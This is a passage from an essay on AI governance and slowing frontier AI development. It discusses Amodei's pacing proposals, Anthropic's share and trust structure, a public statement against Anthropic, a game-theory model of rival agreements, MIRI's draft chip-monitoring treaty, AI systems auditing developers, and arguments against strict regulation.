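In his November essay, Amodei asked for more on all three points. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block training and internal use as well as public release, and states could go further than federal law in most areas. Amodei added that obeying AI laws shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with him about states and lawsuits. Amodei's essay is only an outline, so the wording of the bills Anthropic supports will be better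 evidence of the company's position.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that reviewing models one by one would work. A company would have to convince auditors that a dangerously capable model is safe, and nobody yet knows what a convincing argument would look like. Auditors under pressure might accept weak arguments, and the company would then continue with official approval. Caps and fixed waits avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe.

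### Trustees and founders

Shareholders can normally replace a company's directors, but Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no control. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the arrangement set out in the company's October filing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through a separate company.

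Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but doing so wouldn't reduce that vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want faster growth, which would help if its leaders decided to hold back a profitable model. But if the founders and trustees agreed on a reckless plan, the other shareholders couldn't vote it down. The trust's power has no end date, but the rules allow amendments.

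A board may also have less power in a crisis than it has by law. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

### Public pressure

On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. That decision shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

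Such a statement can hurt a company's recruitment. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a safety practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice once they heard this. Anthropic could likewise lose recruits if candidates came to distrust it. Existing staff also apply some pressure. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

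Investors have not yet had to respond to a substantial slowdown. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei's November essay. But the essay announced only small delays, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long slowdown.

### Agreements between rivals

Companies and countries often argue that they can't slow down unless their rivals do too. Conitzer examines this with a simple game in which two sides each decide whether to start full recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the side that does it, and causes expected damage of r to both. The damage may add up if both start, or the two sides may face one shared danger that is no worse with two projects than with one. The table shows what one side gets:

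| This side | The other side | Damage adds up, r = 0.75 | One shared danger, r = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts | Starts | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Starts | Waits | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Waits | Starts | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| Waits | Waits | 0 | 0 |

If damage adds up, the two sides face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, both end up worse off than if both had waited. An agreement to wait would need penalties, because each side would gain by breaking it.

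With one shared danger, a side benefits from starting only if the other starts too. Once each is confident the other is waiting, neither has a reason to cheat, so reliable inspections might be enough. The result also depends on the size of the danger. If damage adds up but r is only 0.25, both sides gain by starting, so people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about whether they need an agreement.

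Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Lifland thinks making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. Because that is far longer than the American lead over China, he thinks it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement.

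MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, countries would monitor every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, ban training runs above a fixed size, and restrict research that could get around these limits.

Inspectors could find large data centres using satellite images and data on electricity use, and could trace chips through sales records. A ban on research would be much harder to verify, because a new algorithm can fit in a short message. Better algorithms would also let a secret project manage with fewer chips, so even a strict limit on chips would gradually become less effective.

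### AI systems that check each other

Human auditors may be too slow for a company where thousands of AI agents run experiments day and night. Evans and colleagues think public bodies will need their own AI systems. Otherwise, they warn, financial regulators will send business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate AI-run trading. They also want branches of government to check one another. For example, a court's AI could examine whether a government department's AI meets constitutional standards when it assesses risks.

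In AI research, such a system could read a developer's logs every day and flag jobs that looked mislabelled. It would need a law giving it access and allowing officials to act on its findings. The government might also have to rent the model from a company it was inspecting, while that company kept a stronger one for itself.

Officials might stop questioning the AI's output. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, it would be very hard to overrule a superhuman AI's endorsement of an even more capable one.

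### The case against strong checks

Strict rules could protect the largest developers from competition. Logs and audits would cost them a small part of their budgets but might keep a new company out of the market. A cap on the share of its computing power that a developer may use for capabilities research would make it harder for smaller developers to catch up. If the cap were 15 per cent, OpenAI could use the equivalent of about 260,000 H100s for this research and SpaceXAI about 93,000, based on the chips they used at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI could no longer make up for having fewer chips by putting a larger share of them into research. A cap on the total number of chips would be fairer to SpaceXAI, but the largest companies would have more reason to lobby against it.

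Limits might also give the lead to someone less careful. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) replies that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, so losing a few months of research would matter less. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) adds that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. Both arguments would be weaker if China obtained many more chips. Neither addresses the problem of an American company that ignores a voluntary limit while its competitors obey it.

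Finally, a regulator strong enough to stop any developer could itself become a dangerous central power, because whoever controlled it could use it to favour friends. Amodei therefore wants a clearly defined procedure for blocking models. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models, but sees no way to avoid disputed judgement calls while the science of measuring their risks is so immature.

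Fixed limits would leave officials with fewer such decisions. A legislature could set the length of a waiting period, and independent auditors could check that every developer observed it, without anyone choosing which company deserved the best AI. But the wait would be as long for a model that could speed up medical research as for a dangerous one.
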